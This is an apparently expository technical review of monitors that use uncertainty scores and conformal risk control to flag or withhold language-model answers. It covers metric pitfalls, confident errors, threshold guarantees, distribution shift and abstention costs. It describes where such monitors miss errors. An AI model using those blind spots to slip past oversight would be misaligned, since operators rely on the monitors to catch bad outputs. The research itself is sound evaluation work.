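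The study measures such failures with target calibration error. For each target error rate α, it uses the loosest threshold that keeps the error rate on the threshold-setting questions at or below α. It then measures the error rate R(α) that this threshold produces on the test questions. The target calibration error is the average of |R(α) − α| over targets from 5% to 30%. A value of 0.04 means the monitor missed its target by 4 percentage points on average, in either direction.

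Semantic entropy did fairly well by this measure on TriviaQA for three of the models, with values of 0.036 to 0.045. The value for Gemma was 0.215, so an operator who set a 10% error target could easily have got 30% errors. On MedicalQA, where the models answered only 17% to 23% of the questions correctly, the values ranged from 0.196 to 0.598, which is too high for an error target to mean much.

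Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe generally improves an entropy-based score. Their detailed results support this more for scores that need little compute than for semantic entropy. Adding the probe raised the AUROC of a plain token-probability score in ten of the twelve pairs of model and question set, but raised that of semantic entropy in only five. For Ministral on MedicalQA, it lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.772 to 0.628. The biggest gains came where the original score was poor. On TriviaQA, adding the probe raised the AUROC of Qwen's token probabilities from 0.632 to 0.888, which is higher than that of semantic entropy alone and doesn't require generating ten extra answers.

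The researchers acknowledge several limits. They tested only short answers that a grader could compare with a reference, and confident errors may behave differently in long texts or multi-step reasoning. Larger models may fail in other ways, and the pattern in Qwen may depend on its architecture and training. Training that makes a model's answers more uniform would also add to the group at zero entropy. The probe needs graded examples, and the researchers fitted the combined score to the same examples as the probe, so the combined score's results are slightly too good. Where a threshold would deliver no answers, they substitute the model's ordinary error rate, which they describe as lenient towards complete abstention.

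### Two scores with the same AUROC

AUROC averages over all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so it can hide large differences between scores. Suppose a score ranks 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, from most to least uncertain.

- Score A puts 15 wrong answers first, then all 80 right ones, then the other 5 wrong ones.
- Score B puts 20 right answers first, then all 20 wrong ones, then the other 60 right ones.

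With score A, 15 of the 20 wrong answers rank above every right answer and 5 rank below every right answer, so the AUROC is 15/20, or 0.75. With score B, each wrong answer ranks above exactly 60 of the 80 right ones, so the AUROC is 60/80, which is also 0.75. But monitors using the two scores would deliver very different error rates:

| Answers delivered | Error rate with A | Error rate with B |
|---|---|---|
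| 100 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 85 | 5.9% | 23.5% |
| 80 | 6.3% | 25.0% |
| 65 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 60 | 8.3% | 0% |

Score A works best with a loose threshold. The first 15 answers it withholds are all errors, which lowers the error rate to 5.9%. After that, the monitor withholds only correct answers and the error rate rises. With score B, a loose threshold is worse than no monitor, because the first 20 answers withheld are all correct. Withholding 40 answers, however, removes every error from the delivered answers.

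The better score therefore depends on what the operator needs. If an error rate of 10% is acceptable, score A allows 88 answers and score B only 66. If the limit is 5%, score A cannot meet it, but score B still allows 63 answers. A team with time to review only 15 answers would find 15 errors with score A and none with score B.

The 5 wrong answers at the bottom of score A may be confident errors. The 20 right answers at the top of score B could be there because the score counts varied phrasing as uncertainty.

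Gemma's results on TriviaQA look like a real example of this. Semantic entropy and the probe both had an AUROC of 0.752, but their target calibration errors were 0.215 and 0.074, respectively. An operator who saw only the AUROCs would have had no reason to look for this gap. The 0.215 estimate is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.149, so the true gap could be much smaller.

### Ten identical wrong function calls

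The choice of metric can also change which of two scores ranks higher. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) studied function calls, the structured text that a language model writes to make other software act, for example to look up a price or transfer money. A wrong call may be impossible to undo, so a score is most useful before the software runs the call. The study tested eight models with up to 12 billion parameters on about 1,000 requests, some of which needed several calls or a choice between several functions.

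One study compared semantic entropy with a much simpler score, the probability of the whole function call, which is computed from a single answer. For semantic entropy, the study grouped calls by structure, so two calls with the same arguments in a different order counted as the same. It also tested a version of the simpler score that uses only tokens where the model has a real choice, such as a function's name or an argument's value, and skips the punctuation that the format requires.

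Besides AUROC, they measured how much of the possible reduction in errors each score achieved as the system rejected more calls. On this scale a perfect ranking gets 1 and random rejection gets 0.

| Score | AUROC | Rejecting up to 30% | Rejecting up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the call | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Probability, meaningful tokens only | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

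The probability of the function call has a higher AUROC than semantic entropy. Semantic entropy does better when the system rejects at most 30% of calls, but call probability does better at 50%. The differences are small, and Ye and colleagues did not test the rejection results for significance. However, semantic entropy was ahead at 30% on all eight overlapping sets of requests that the available functions could satisfy. Ye and colleagues point out that a deployed system would reject calls at rates of up to 30%, where semantic entropy does better despite its lower AUROC.

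Resampling works less well for function calls than for questions in plain language because a model can repeat the same mistake in every sample. In one case, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to look up the value of a sculpture wrongly added the year 1882 as an argument. The model gave nearly every token a probability close to 1, and a slightly lower one to the mistaken word "year". All the extra samples contained the same mistake and differed only in details such as the style of quotation mark.

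Semantic entropy can miss uncertainty that the probability of the call captures. If a mistaken token has a probability of 0.95, it appears in all ten samples about 60% of the time. Semantic entropy then shows no uncertainty about that token, but the probability of the call still includes the 0.95. Function calls vary little because the prompt lists the available functions and the format fixes most of the rest. Their tokens had an average probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 on a set of ordinary questions, and ten samples fell into an average of 3.4 groups instead of 6.4.

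Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.5 produced more disagreement among the samples and increased the AUROC of semantic entropy by 0.04 on the combined requests. Semantic entropy then matched or slightly exceeded the basic probability score, but used ten times as much compute. Whether an error looks confident therefore depends partly on how the operator samples. More samples or a higher temperature would expose some confident errors, but probably not those where the model consistently gives the same false answer.

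On requests that required several function calls and a choice of functions, rejecting the 30% most uncertain raised accuracy from 79% to 86%. That still left 14% of the executed requests wrong, which would be far too many for money transfers.

Ye and colleagues also point out that AUROC, unlike accuracy, can't be averaged across tasks to get an overall figure. Suppose that on one task right answers get an uncertainty score of 0.1 and wrong ones 0.2, and on another right answers get 0.3 and wrong ones 0.4. The AUROC is 1 on each task. If the system receives both tasks in equal numbers, the AUROC for the two together is 0.75, because right answers on the second task have higher uncertainty scores than wrong answers on the first. A monitor that uses one threshold for all requests has the same problem. Mixing tasks made little difference in their data, but those tasks were closely related.

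### Scores that point the wrong way

Recommendations are a harder case. *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight uncertainty scores on two 8-billion-parameter models, using the same 4,000 cases for each. In each case, the model ranked 20 news articles, books, films or businesses for a user. A ranking counted as an error if the item the user chose was missing from the top ten.

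For Llama 3.1, the best score had an AUROC of 0.628, and the other seven were between 0.519 and 0.546. The best score is the total probability the model assigns to items outside the top ten of its existing ranking when it is prompted to pick a single item by letter. Even with this score, withholding the most uncertain fifth of the rankings lowered the error rate only from about 39% to 35.5%.

For Qwen3, six of the eight scores had AUROCs below 0.5, including the one that was best for Llama. The lowest AUROC, 0.381, was for a consistency measure, the disagreement among five sampled rankings, so a bad ranking looked more consistent than a good one about 62% of the time. A monitor using that measure would tend to withhold good rankings and deliver bad ones.

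An operator with graded examples could notice this and reverse the score, turning 0.381 into 0.619. But on Llama the same measure worked as intended, though barely, at 0.533, so an operator without graded examples from the particular model would not know whether to reverse it.

These results are probably worse than a monitor would get on factual questions. A user may like several of the 20 items, but the study counts only the one the user chose as correct, so many of the "errors" may be reasonable recommendations. A model can also give consistent rankings without using any information about the user. About 46% of Llama's rankings listed the candidates in the order given or in reverse, which a model can repeat perfectly.

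Scores also transfer poorly from one task to another. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) ranked 46 scores by AUROC on each of four tasks. When the model stayed the same and the task changed, the agreement between rankings was only 0.09 to 0.13, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When the task stayed the same and the model changed, it was 0.30 to 0.71. A developer who finds the best score for trivia questions has therefore learned almost nothing about which score to use for summaries.

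The scores worked worst when the models had to answer from documents supplied with the question. For Llama 2 13B on that task, the best predictor of errors was the number of tokens in the answer, with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the best uncertainty score. Longer answers contain more claims, and the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Developers testing a score should therefore compare it with answer length, which is easy to measure.

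Uncertainty may be the wrong signal for this task. A claim counts as an error if the documents do not support it, even if it is true, and a model may be certain of something it learned in training. The newest of the three models that Agnimo and colleagues tested dates from around the end of 2023, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current systems.

In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on questions about images. The best kind of score depended on the length of the answer. Semantic entropy provided little information on multiple-choice questions, because ten samples formed only 1.4 to 2.3 groups on average and the entropy was often 0. Token probabilities did nearly as well as the best method on short answers, but only when the researchers measured them at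 a temperature of 1. The AUROC of one such score fell from 0.75 to 0.62 at a temperature of 0.1, which the researchers used to generate the answers.

In the same study, larger models were also better at judging their own answers. For models with 26 billion parameters or more, asking the model whether its answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.76 on long answers, compared with 0.72 for the best method based on repeated sampling. This is one of the few signs that some uncertainty scores might get better at finding errors as models improve.

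Still, Seifi and colleagues conclude that no method is ready for safe deployment. When they allowed an error rate of 20% among delivered answers, the models could answer 46% of the questions on average using the best single method. The models were right on 61% of the questions, so a perfect uncertainty score would have let them answer about 76%. An error rate of 20% is already far too high for the medical and driving systems they cite as motivation.

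### How repeatable current models are

Most of these studies use small models from 2025 or earlier. The strongest models in late 2026 make far fewer mistakes on easy questions, but their answers still vary.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google released in November, measures this variation directly. It contains 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, grouped into families of four related questions. The five best of the 18 models tested were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. When they had to succeed consistently across a whole family, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the 92.4% score, according to Rojas (2026) in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

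Independent mistakes would explain much of this drop. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time. The size of the drop suggests that the mistakes are scattered over many families. The top five models also succeeded at least once in every family. Both facts fit occasional slips, which repeated sampling can expose, better than they fit fixed false beliefs about whole topics.

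But these results do not rule out confident errors. Since each family contains four different prompts, a model could misread one picture every time and still succeed on the other three. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with errors on text. If a model misidentifies a colour in an image, it may well make the same mistake on each attempt. Kelly and colleagues also chose prompts partly because failure on them would be surprising, so the error rates do not describe ordinary use. They measured how reliable the answers were but did not test whether an uncertainty score would have caught the wrong ones.

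*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first benchmark report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, tested leading chatbots on everyday questions. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. For ten weeks, staff put the same questions to the chatbots every day. They then graded repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand for accuracy, sources, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

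Full Fact describes the results as mixed. The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims circulating about the more sensitive topics. In a handful of cases their answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped answering coherently. A consistency measure has a good chance of catching failures like these.

Other mistakes in the report would be much harder to catch this way. Some chatbots presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A model that learned a benefit rate before the government changed it will probably give the old rate each time, unless it looks up the new one. Its answers would agree, so a consistency measure would rate them as safe. Checking the answer against a current official page could catch the mistake.

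## Setting a threshold with a statistical guarantee

A score that finds errors helps a monitor only if a threshold set using graded outputs gives similar results after deployment. This is the second premise of the case for monitoring, and it can fail by chance alone. An operator who tries many thresholds on a few hundred graded outputs and keeps the best one has partly selected it for luck. Conformal risk control, a statistical method, corrects for this and works with any uncertainty score, even a poor one. It cannot correct for differences between the questions users ask and those in the graded set, which can make thresholds fail badly.

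### From graded outputs to a threshold

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended conformal prediction, a way of attaching guaranteed error rates to predictions that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. For a monitor, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the system on realistic inputs and have people, or a trusted checker, grade the outputs. These graded outputs form the calibration set.
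2. Choose the error to limit and the limit itself. Suppose the operator wants the monitor to flag at most 5% of good outputs. Only the good outputs in the calibration set then matter, because a flag on a bad one is not a false alarm.
3. For each candidate threshold, count how many of the n good outputs it would flag. Call this number k.
4. Correct for the small sample by using (k + 1)/(n + 1) in place of k/n, as if one more good output had arrived and the monitor had flagged it.
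5. Among the thresholds with a corrected rate of 5% or less, take the one that flags the most outputs, since it also catches the most errors.

With 199 good outputs, the corrected rate is (k + 1)/200, so k can be at most 9. The operator ranks the outputs by uncertainty, sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score and flags any output that scores above it.

If no two scores are equal, a new good output from the same source then has exactly a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the joint ranking, and the monitor flags the output only if its score ranks in the top ten. Whatever the model or score, this reasoning requires only exchangeability, which means that the new output could have swapped places with any calibration output without changing the probabilities.

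The correction matters most in small samples. With 100 good outputs, 5 flags would be exactly 5%, but the corrected rule allows only 4. With 18 good outputs, even a threshold that flags none of them fails, because 1/19 is more than 5%, so the only way to meet the guarantee is a monitor that never raises an alarm.

### On average, or with high probability

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected, but the operator has only one. If 9 of 199 good outputs in the calibration set are flagged, the true false-alarm rate is above 5% for about 46% of possible calibration sets, and above 7% for about 10% of them. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) warns that its own guarantee is also an average, so a system can exceed its limit on a test without contradicting the guarantee.

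An operator who wants more assurance can choose a confidence level as well as a limit on the false-alarm rate. To be 90% confident that the true rate is at most 5%, the operator can allow at most 5 flags among the 199 good outputs, instead of 9. The true rate then exceeds 5% for about 6% of calibration sets. The average false-alarm rate is 3%, but the monitor flags fewer outputs of every kind and so misses more errors.

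The basic method also requires an error measure that moves in only one direction as the threshold gets stricter. False alarms meet this condition, because a stricter threshold flags everything that a looser one does and possibly more. Selective risk, the error rate among delivered answers, doesn't meet it, because withholding a right answer raises the error rate among the rest. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the condition fails, the method can miss its target by almost any amount.

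One way around this is to limit the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, as *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* does. That share can only fall as the system withholds more answers. But this is a weaker target than it sounds, because a system that answers 100 questions out of 1,000 and gets 50 of them wrong meets a 5% limit, although half of the answers its users receive are wrong.

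The alternative is to compute a confidence bound on selective risk at each threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) uses the number of delivered answers and the number of errors among them to calculate the highest plausible true error rate. It then chooses the threshold that delivers the most answers while keeping that rate within the limit. Suppose a threshold delivers 300 calibration answers, 20 of them wrong, for an observed error rate of 6.7%. At 90% confidence, the upper bound on the true error rate is about 9% with the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) method and about 13% with Hoeffding's simpler formula. If the limit is 10%, the threshold passes only with the Clopper–Pearson bound.

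Each additional threshold tested this way is another chance for one to pass by luck. Dong and Shinnou's proof accounts for this by dividing the permitted failure probability among the thresholds. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) avoids the need for this division by starting with the strictest threshold, loosening it one step at a time and stopping at the first failure. Dong and Shinnou's experiments use neither method, so their formal guarantee does not strictly cover the thresholds they report.

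### Stopping an answer while the model writes it

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested both the average and the high-probability versions on a monitor that acts before the answer is complete. After each step of a solution or turn of a conversation, a separate verifier model estimates the probability that the output so far is correct or harmless. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this probability falls below a threshold that is the same at every step.

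In the mathematics test, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of problems from the MATH benchmark, and Mistral 7B solved 26%. The verifier was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to judge steps of mathematical reasoning. The test on harmful content used two datasets. One contained conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into bad behaviour, with Meta's general-purpose Llama Guard as the verifier. The other was FineHarm, with a small verifier trained for that data.

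They compared their monitor with e-valuator, a more complex system that learns how the score histories of right and wrong outputs differ and runs a statistical test on the accumulated evidence. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives approximate results for the average version at a false-alarm limit of 20%. Power is the share of bad outputs that a monitor catches, and delay is how far into the output the monitor raises the alarm.

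| Test | Power, single threshold | Power, e-valuator | Delay, single threshold | Delay, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral 7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Provoked conversations | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The false-alarm rates of the single-threshold monitors stayed within their limits on every dataset. One version of e-valuator exceeded the two strictest limits, 5% and 10%, on Mistral's solutions. The average delays are not fully comparable, because each includes only the bad outputs that the monitor caught. On the provoked conversations, the single threshold may seem faster partly because it missed the cases in which problems took longer to appear.

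The verifier made far more difference than the choice of monitor. Schirmer and colleagues repeated the Mistral test using the model's own token probabilities, scoring each step by its lowest one. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the monitors using the external verifier caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while those using token probabilities caught about half. The guarantee was valid for both, and it would hold even for a random score, which would catch 30% of the errors at a 30% limit. The guarantee therefore doesn't show an operator whether a score is useful. Here, the better score required running a second model at every step.

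### A limit on false alarms is not a limit on errors

Suppose Haiku and Mistral each attempt 1,000 problems, with the catch rates above and false alarms at the full 20%.

| | Right, delivered | Wrong, delivered | Error rate among delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 720 | 25 | 3.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 208 | 148 | 42% |

The two monitors have the same limit and nearly the same power, but more than 40% of the solutions that pass Mistral's monitor are wrong. An operator concerned about errors reaching users has to limit those errors directly.

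Schirmer and colleagues show how to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee on missed errors. The calculation uses the incorrect outputs in the calibration set instead of the correct ones, and the operator chooses the threshold that flags the fewest outputs while keeping missed errors within the limit. The researchers know of no other monitoring tool for language models that offers this guarantee. In their mathematics test, strict limits on missed errors produced many false alarms, with more for Haiku than for Mistral.

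The operator also needs wrong outputs to calibrate on, at least 19 for a 5% limit on missed errors. A model that is right 97% of the time makes 19 mistakes in roughly 630 answers, and someone has to grade all 630 to find them. Finding 199 mistakes would require grading about 6,600 answers. Calibrating against missed errors therefore takes more grading as models improve.

The operator can fix either the false alarm rate or the share of errors caught, but the score then determines the other. With token probabilities on Mistral, for example, no threshold keeps false alarms below 30% and also catches 90% of the errors.

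All of these guarantees apply to errors as the grader defines them. On TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou count an answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference is high enough, and Qwen2.5 3B gets 16% of the questions wrong. Kotte requires an exact match and reports a 55% error rate for the same model and benchmark. The prompts and the samples of questions may differ too, but the grading rule probably explains much of the gap. A 10% limit on errors under the similarity rule could allow many answers that a user would call wrong.

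### Users and groups inside the average

A limit that holds across all users can fail for some of them. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which sets separate limits for different parts of an agent's tool calls, shows that a group's error rate can be as high as the overall limit divided by the group's share of cases. If a tenth of the questions are in Welsh and the overall limit is 5%, the system can get half of the Welsh questions wrong and still meet the limit, if it makes no mistakes on the rest.

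Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured the problem on multiple-choice science questions. They set one threshold for all questions, intended to keep errors among delivered answers at or below 10% with 95% confidence, and repeated the test on 500 random splits of the data. For Qwen3 4B, the error rate on the test half exceeded the limit in 11% of splits, above the intended maximum of 5%. They attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions. Part of the excess may be noise in the test half, and they also chose among 100 thresholds without correcting for multiple testing. When they changed the mix of easy and hard questions between calibration and test, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

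The proposed remedy is to calibrate a threshold for each group. The system first tries the threshold for the question's difficulty level, then a more general one if that fails. The method divides the permitted failure probability among the groups so that all the guarantees hold together. With this method, Qwen3 4B had no violations in 500 trials in which the mix stayed the same, but it answered only 48% of the questions instead of 85%. Its error rate fell to 1.8%, far below the permitted 10%, so the method withheld many answers that the operator's limit would have allowed. Gemma 3 4B answered 8%, down from 29% with a single threshold.

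In the main test, Salem and colleagues defined the difficulty groups using the uncertainty score itself, which is circular. They repeated the changed-mix test with groups based on another model's score, and the single threshold still failed.

Guarantees of this kind exist only for groups that the operator has named in advance and can sample. With five groups, a 10% limit and 95% confidence overall, each group needs at least 44 delivered calibration answers before any threshold can pass, even if none of the answers is wrong. Small groups, such as those defined by rare languages or unusual medical conditions, will often have too few answers. No method of this kind can give a guarantee for each individual user, because no operator has a calibration set for one person.

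### When deployment differs from calibration

The ranking argument fails when new outputs come from a different source than the calibration set. Both *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* and *Beyond Aggregate Risk* prove that the average error can then rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new data. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two sources. If half of the calibration questions were hard, 60% of users' questions are hard, and nothing else has changed, the distance is 0.10. A 5% limit on the average error would then rise to 15% at worst.

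The real increase would usually be smaller. If the error rate is 2% on easy questions and 8% on hard ones, the overall rate rises from 5% to 5.6%. But an operator rarely knows the distance, and for a new subject or a new kind of user it can be so large that the bound is useless.

Kotte tested a more drastic change, using language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters that extract names from text, fill in structured records, answer questions or choose among options. The guarantee held when calibration and test data came from the same dataset. Of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and error limit, the best method found a certifiable threshold for 80, and none exceeded its limit on the test data. Over five random splits, 1 of 409 certificates failed.

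Kotte then calibrated thresholds on one dataset and tested them on another, with a 10% limit on the error rate among delivered outputs. Thresholds calibrated for extracting names from news articles were tested on social media posts and Wikipedia, and thresholds calibrated on trivia questions were tested on questions people had typed into Google. In 14 of 16 transfers, the error rate exceeded the limit, ranging from 19% to 100%. The other two transfers met the limit because almost no outputs were delivered.

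In these transfers, the models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new data before any filtering, and Kotte could not certify any of the Qwen models at 10% even on the two source datasets. The 14 failures therefore do not clearly show that new data broke a valid guarantee. Smaller changes in the data also seem to cause violations. When Kotte split datasets by their original order, which roughly follows publication date or source, fixed thresholds violated their limits in 15 of 25 cases.

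Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, measured how well thresholds transfer for 19 uncertainty scores. They chose thresholds on 500 questions to catch a given share of the wrong answers, applied them to 1,000 test questions, and recorded the difference between the intended and the actual share. They averaged this difference over all targets from 0% to 100%. For Llama 3 8B tested on TriviaQA, the average differences in percentage points were:

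| Score | Calibrated on TriviaQA | On other factual questions | On school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Average token log-probability | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| Probe on activations | 4.6 | 2.9 | 14.2 |
| Probability of "True" | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |

Most scores came close to their targets when the calibration questions resembled the test questions, even without a formal guarantee. Stated confidence still missed by a wide margin, probably because models use only a few round numbers and many answers share the same one. With mathematics as the calibration set, an operator who used the probability of "True" and aimed to catch 80% of errors could easily have caught only 55%. Semantic entropy was one of only four scores that missed their targets by less than 10 points in every test. On GPT-4o-mini, its threshold came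 slightly closer to the target on trivia questions when it was calibrated on mathematics than when it was calibrated on trivia.

Bakman and colleagues' result looks much less alarming than Kotte's, partly because the two studies measure different things. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, both before and after a change in users' questions, and only unflagged answers are delivered. If the model's own error rate rises from 10% to 40%, the error rate among delivered answers rises from 2.7% to 14.3%. The threshold has transferred perfectly by Bakman and colleagues' measure, but the error rate among delivered answers would now exceed an operator's limit of 10%.

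Better scores can reduce how often the error rate exceeds the limit when conditions change. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) set thresholds for a 10% error limit at 90% confidence and tested them in nine changed environments, three times each. With the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's plain confidence as the score, the error rate among delivered answers exceeded the limit in 15 of the 27 tests. With a score trained to predict errors, it exceeded the limit in 5. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the counts were 5 and 3. The formal guarantee did not cover the failures that remained with the trained score.

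### Recalibrating, watching for drift and refusing to certify

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* proves that when the data change, calibrating again on fresh graded outputs from the new source restores the guarantee. Salem and colleagues restored theirs this way after changing the prompts. A few hundred outputs graded as good are enough to set a limit on false alarms.

If the operator knows how the mix of questions has changed, the old grades can still be useful. If users now ask twice as many legal questions, for example, the operator can count each legal question in the calibration set twice. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends the theory to such weights but warns that large ones may require larger calibration samples. Suppose 10 of 500 calibration questions are medical and half of the live questions are. Each medical question then counts 25 times, so ten answers carry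 half of the total weight. Weighting also assumes that the model is as accurate on each type of question as before, and it can't help with a type that is missing from the calibration set.

An operator can look for changes by comparing the distribution of live scores with that of the calibration set. This needs no grades, but it will miss a model that has become less accurate while its scores look the same. A graded sample can detect this. Among 200 good outputs, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate flags about 10, and one whose rate has doubled flags about 20. A sample of this size is usually enough to detect the doubling, but not a rise to 6%. Repeated checks need a correction, because an ordinary test run every week will eventually report a change that hasn't happened. Schirmer and colleagues point to statistical methods that remain valid however often the operator checks.

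A system could also adjust its threshold automatically, tightening it after errors and loosening it after successes. But users report errors only in answers they receive. Kotte proves that a system which learns only from delivered answers cannot guarantee their error rate when the data can change arbitrarily. The system must decide whether to deliver an answer before anyone knows if it is right, so in the worst case the first answer it delivers is wrong, and the error rate at that point is 100%.

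Ordinary changes in users' questions are much milder than this worst case, but a growing number of false alarms can still go unnoticed if withheld answers aren't graded. Kotte also tested an automatic adjustment on the 16 transfers, and it failed on 14 of them. That test is weak evidence against adjustment in general, because the update formula as printed makes it easier for answers to be delivered after an error.

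A monitor that received grades for every output, including those it withheld, met the limit in all 16 transfers. On easier data it delivered between 65% and 97% of outputs. To get this feedback in practice, an operator would have to send some withheld answers to a grader or check all of them automatically. An operator who can run a reliable automatic checker on every output may prefer to use its results instead of an uncertainty score.

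The method can end without certifying any threshold if the data do not support the limit. In that case, Dong and Shinnou's procedure reports that the limit is unattainable. With semantic entropy on TriviaQA, a 5% limit and the exact bound, no threshold passed in 34 of 100 random splits for Qwen2.5 3B, while at least one passed in every split for Qwen2.5 14B. When a threshold did pass, the smaller model answered 24% of the questions and the larger one 62%. An operator who finds that no threshold passes can grade more outputs, find a better score or model, or relax the limit. As a simpler check beforehand, Kotte recommends grading a sample from the intended setting and comparing the model's error rate with the limit, because a model whose error rate exceeds the limit must withhold some minimum share of its answers under any method.

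The guarantee holds only if the operator accepts the procedure's refusals. For Vicuna 13B on a test of common sense, Dong and Shinnou's procedure refused to certify a threshold in 86 of 100 splits at the 5% limit. In the 14 splits where a threshold passed, the error rate on the test questions averaged 5.5%. The guarantee limits how often the procedure certifies a bad threshold across all runs, including those where it refuses, so if only a few runs certify a threshold, most of those thresholds can be bad. An operator who keeps drawing new calibration sets until a threshold passes is selecting for lucky draws, and the stated confidence no longer applies.

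## How many good answers a monitor withholds

The third premise is that acting on an uncertainty score prevents more harm than it causes. A monitor that withholds answers causes harm mostly by withholding right ones, which happens because of errors in the score. If the score were perfect, the monitor would withhold only wrong answers, but it would still have to withhold a minimum share of all answers if the model were wrong more often than the operator allows.

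### The smallest share a monitor can withhold

Let μ be the share of all answers that are wrong, and α the highest error rate the operator accepts among delivered answers. Suppose the monitor has a perfect score and withholds only wrong answers, which make up a share w of the total. It then delivers a share 1 − w, of which μ − w is wrong. To meet the limit it needs

(μ − w)/(1 − w) ≤ α,

which is the same as

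w ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

This minimum is called the abstention floor. If 24% of answers are wrong and the limit is 10%, the floor is 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%. Out of 1,000 answers with 240 wrong, the monitor has to withhold at least 156, which leaves 84 errors among 844 answers. Withholding 140 (24% minus 10%) is not enough, because it would leave 100 errors among 860 answers, or 11.6%.

The case comes from Kotte, who proves the floor and applies it to a 72-billion-parameter model extracting names from news articles. For a 3-billion-parameter model with a 42% error rate on the same task, the floor is 35.6%. Kotte gives partial credit for incomplete lists of names, so the larger model's 24% error rate is an average loss of credit and not strictly the share of outputs that are wrong. The floor still holds with partial credit, but because withholding a half-right output removes only half an error, a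 perfect uncertainty score can reach the floor only if at least 15.6% of the outputs are completely wrong.

Kotte also calculated floors for a 10% limit on eight datasets, using average error rates for five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters:

| Task | Error rate | Minimum withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in structured records | 3.3% | 0% |
| Multiple choice, humanities | 33.3% | 25.9% |
| Names in news articles | 35.6% | 28.4% |
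| Trivia questions | 44.1% | 37.9% |
| Names in social media posts | 48.0% | 42.2% |
| Multiple choice, science and mathematics | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| Names in Wikipedia | 54.0% | 48.9% |
| Questions typed into Google | 80.4% | 78.2% |

These are small, older models that answered without a search tool, and the strict grading of trivia and Google questions rates them lower than a user would. A current leading model would have much lower floors on most of these tasks. But the same formula applies to any model, and an operator needs only a graded sample to use it.

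### What an imperfect score adds

A real score also leads the monitor to withhold right answers. Let π be the share of withheld answers that are wrong. The errors that get through are then μ − πw, and the same algebra gives

w = (μ − α)/(π − α).

For the 1,000 answers with 240 wrong and a limit of 10%, the cost rises quickly as π falls:

| Share of withheld answers that are wrong | Withheld | Errors caught | Right answers lost | Right answers delivered |
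|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 156 | 156 | 0 | 760 |
| 75% | 216 | 162 | 54 | 706 |
| 50% | 350 | 175 | 175 | 585 |
| 40% | 467 | 187 | 280 | 480 |
| 24% | 1,000 | 240 | 760 | 0 |

The score in the last row contains no information. Withholding answers at random leaves the error rate at 24%, so the monitor can meet the limit only by withholding every answer. If half of the withheld answers are wrong, the monitor has to withhold 350 answers to meet the limit, and users lose 23% of all the right answers. Under Chow's rule, whether this loss is acceptable depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a missing one.

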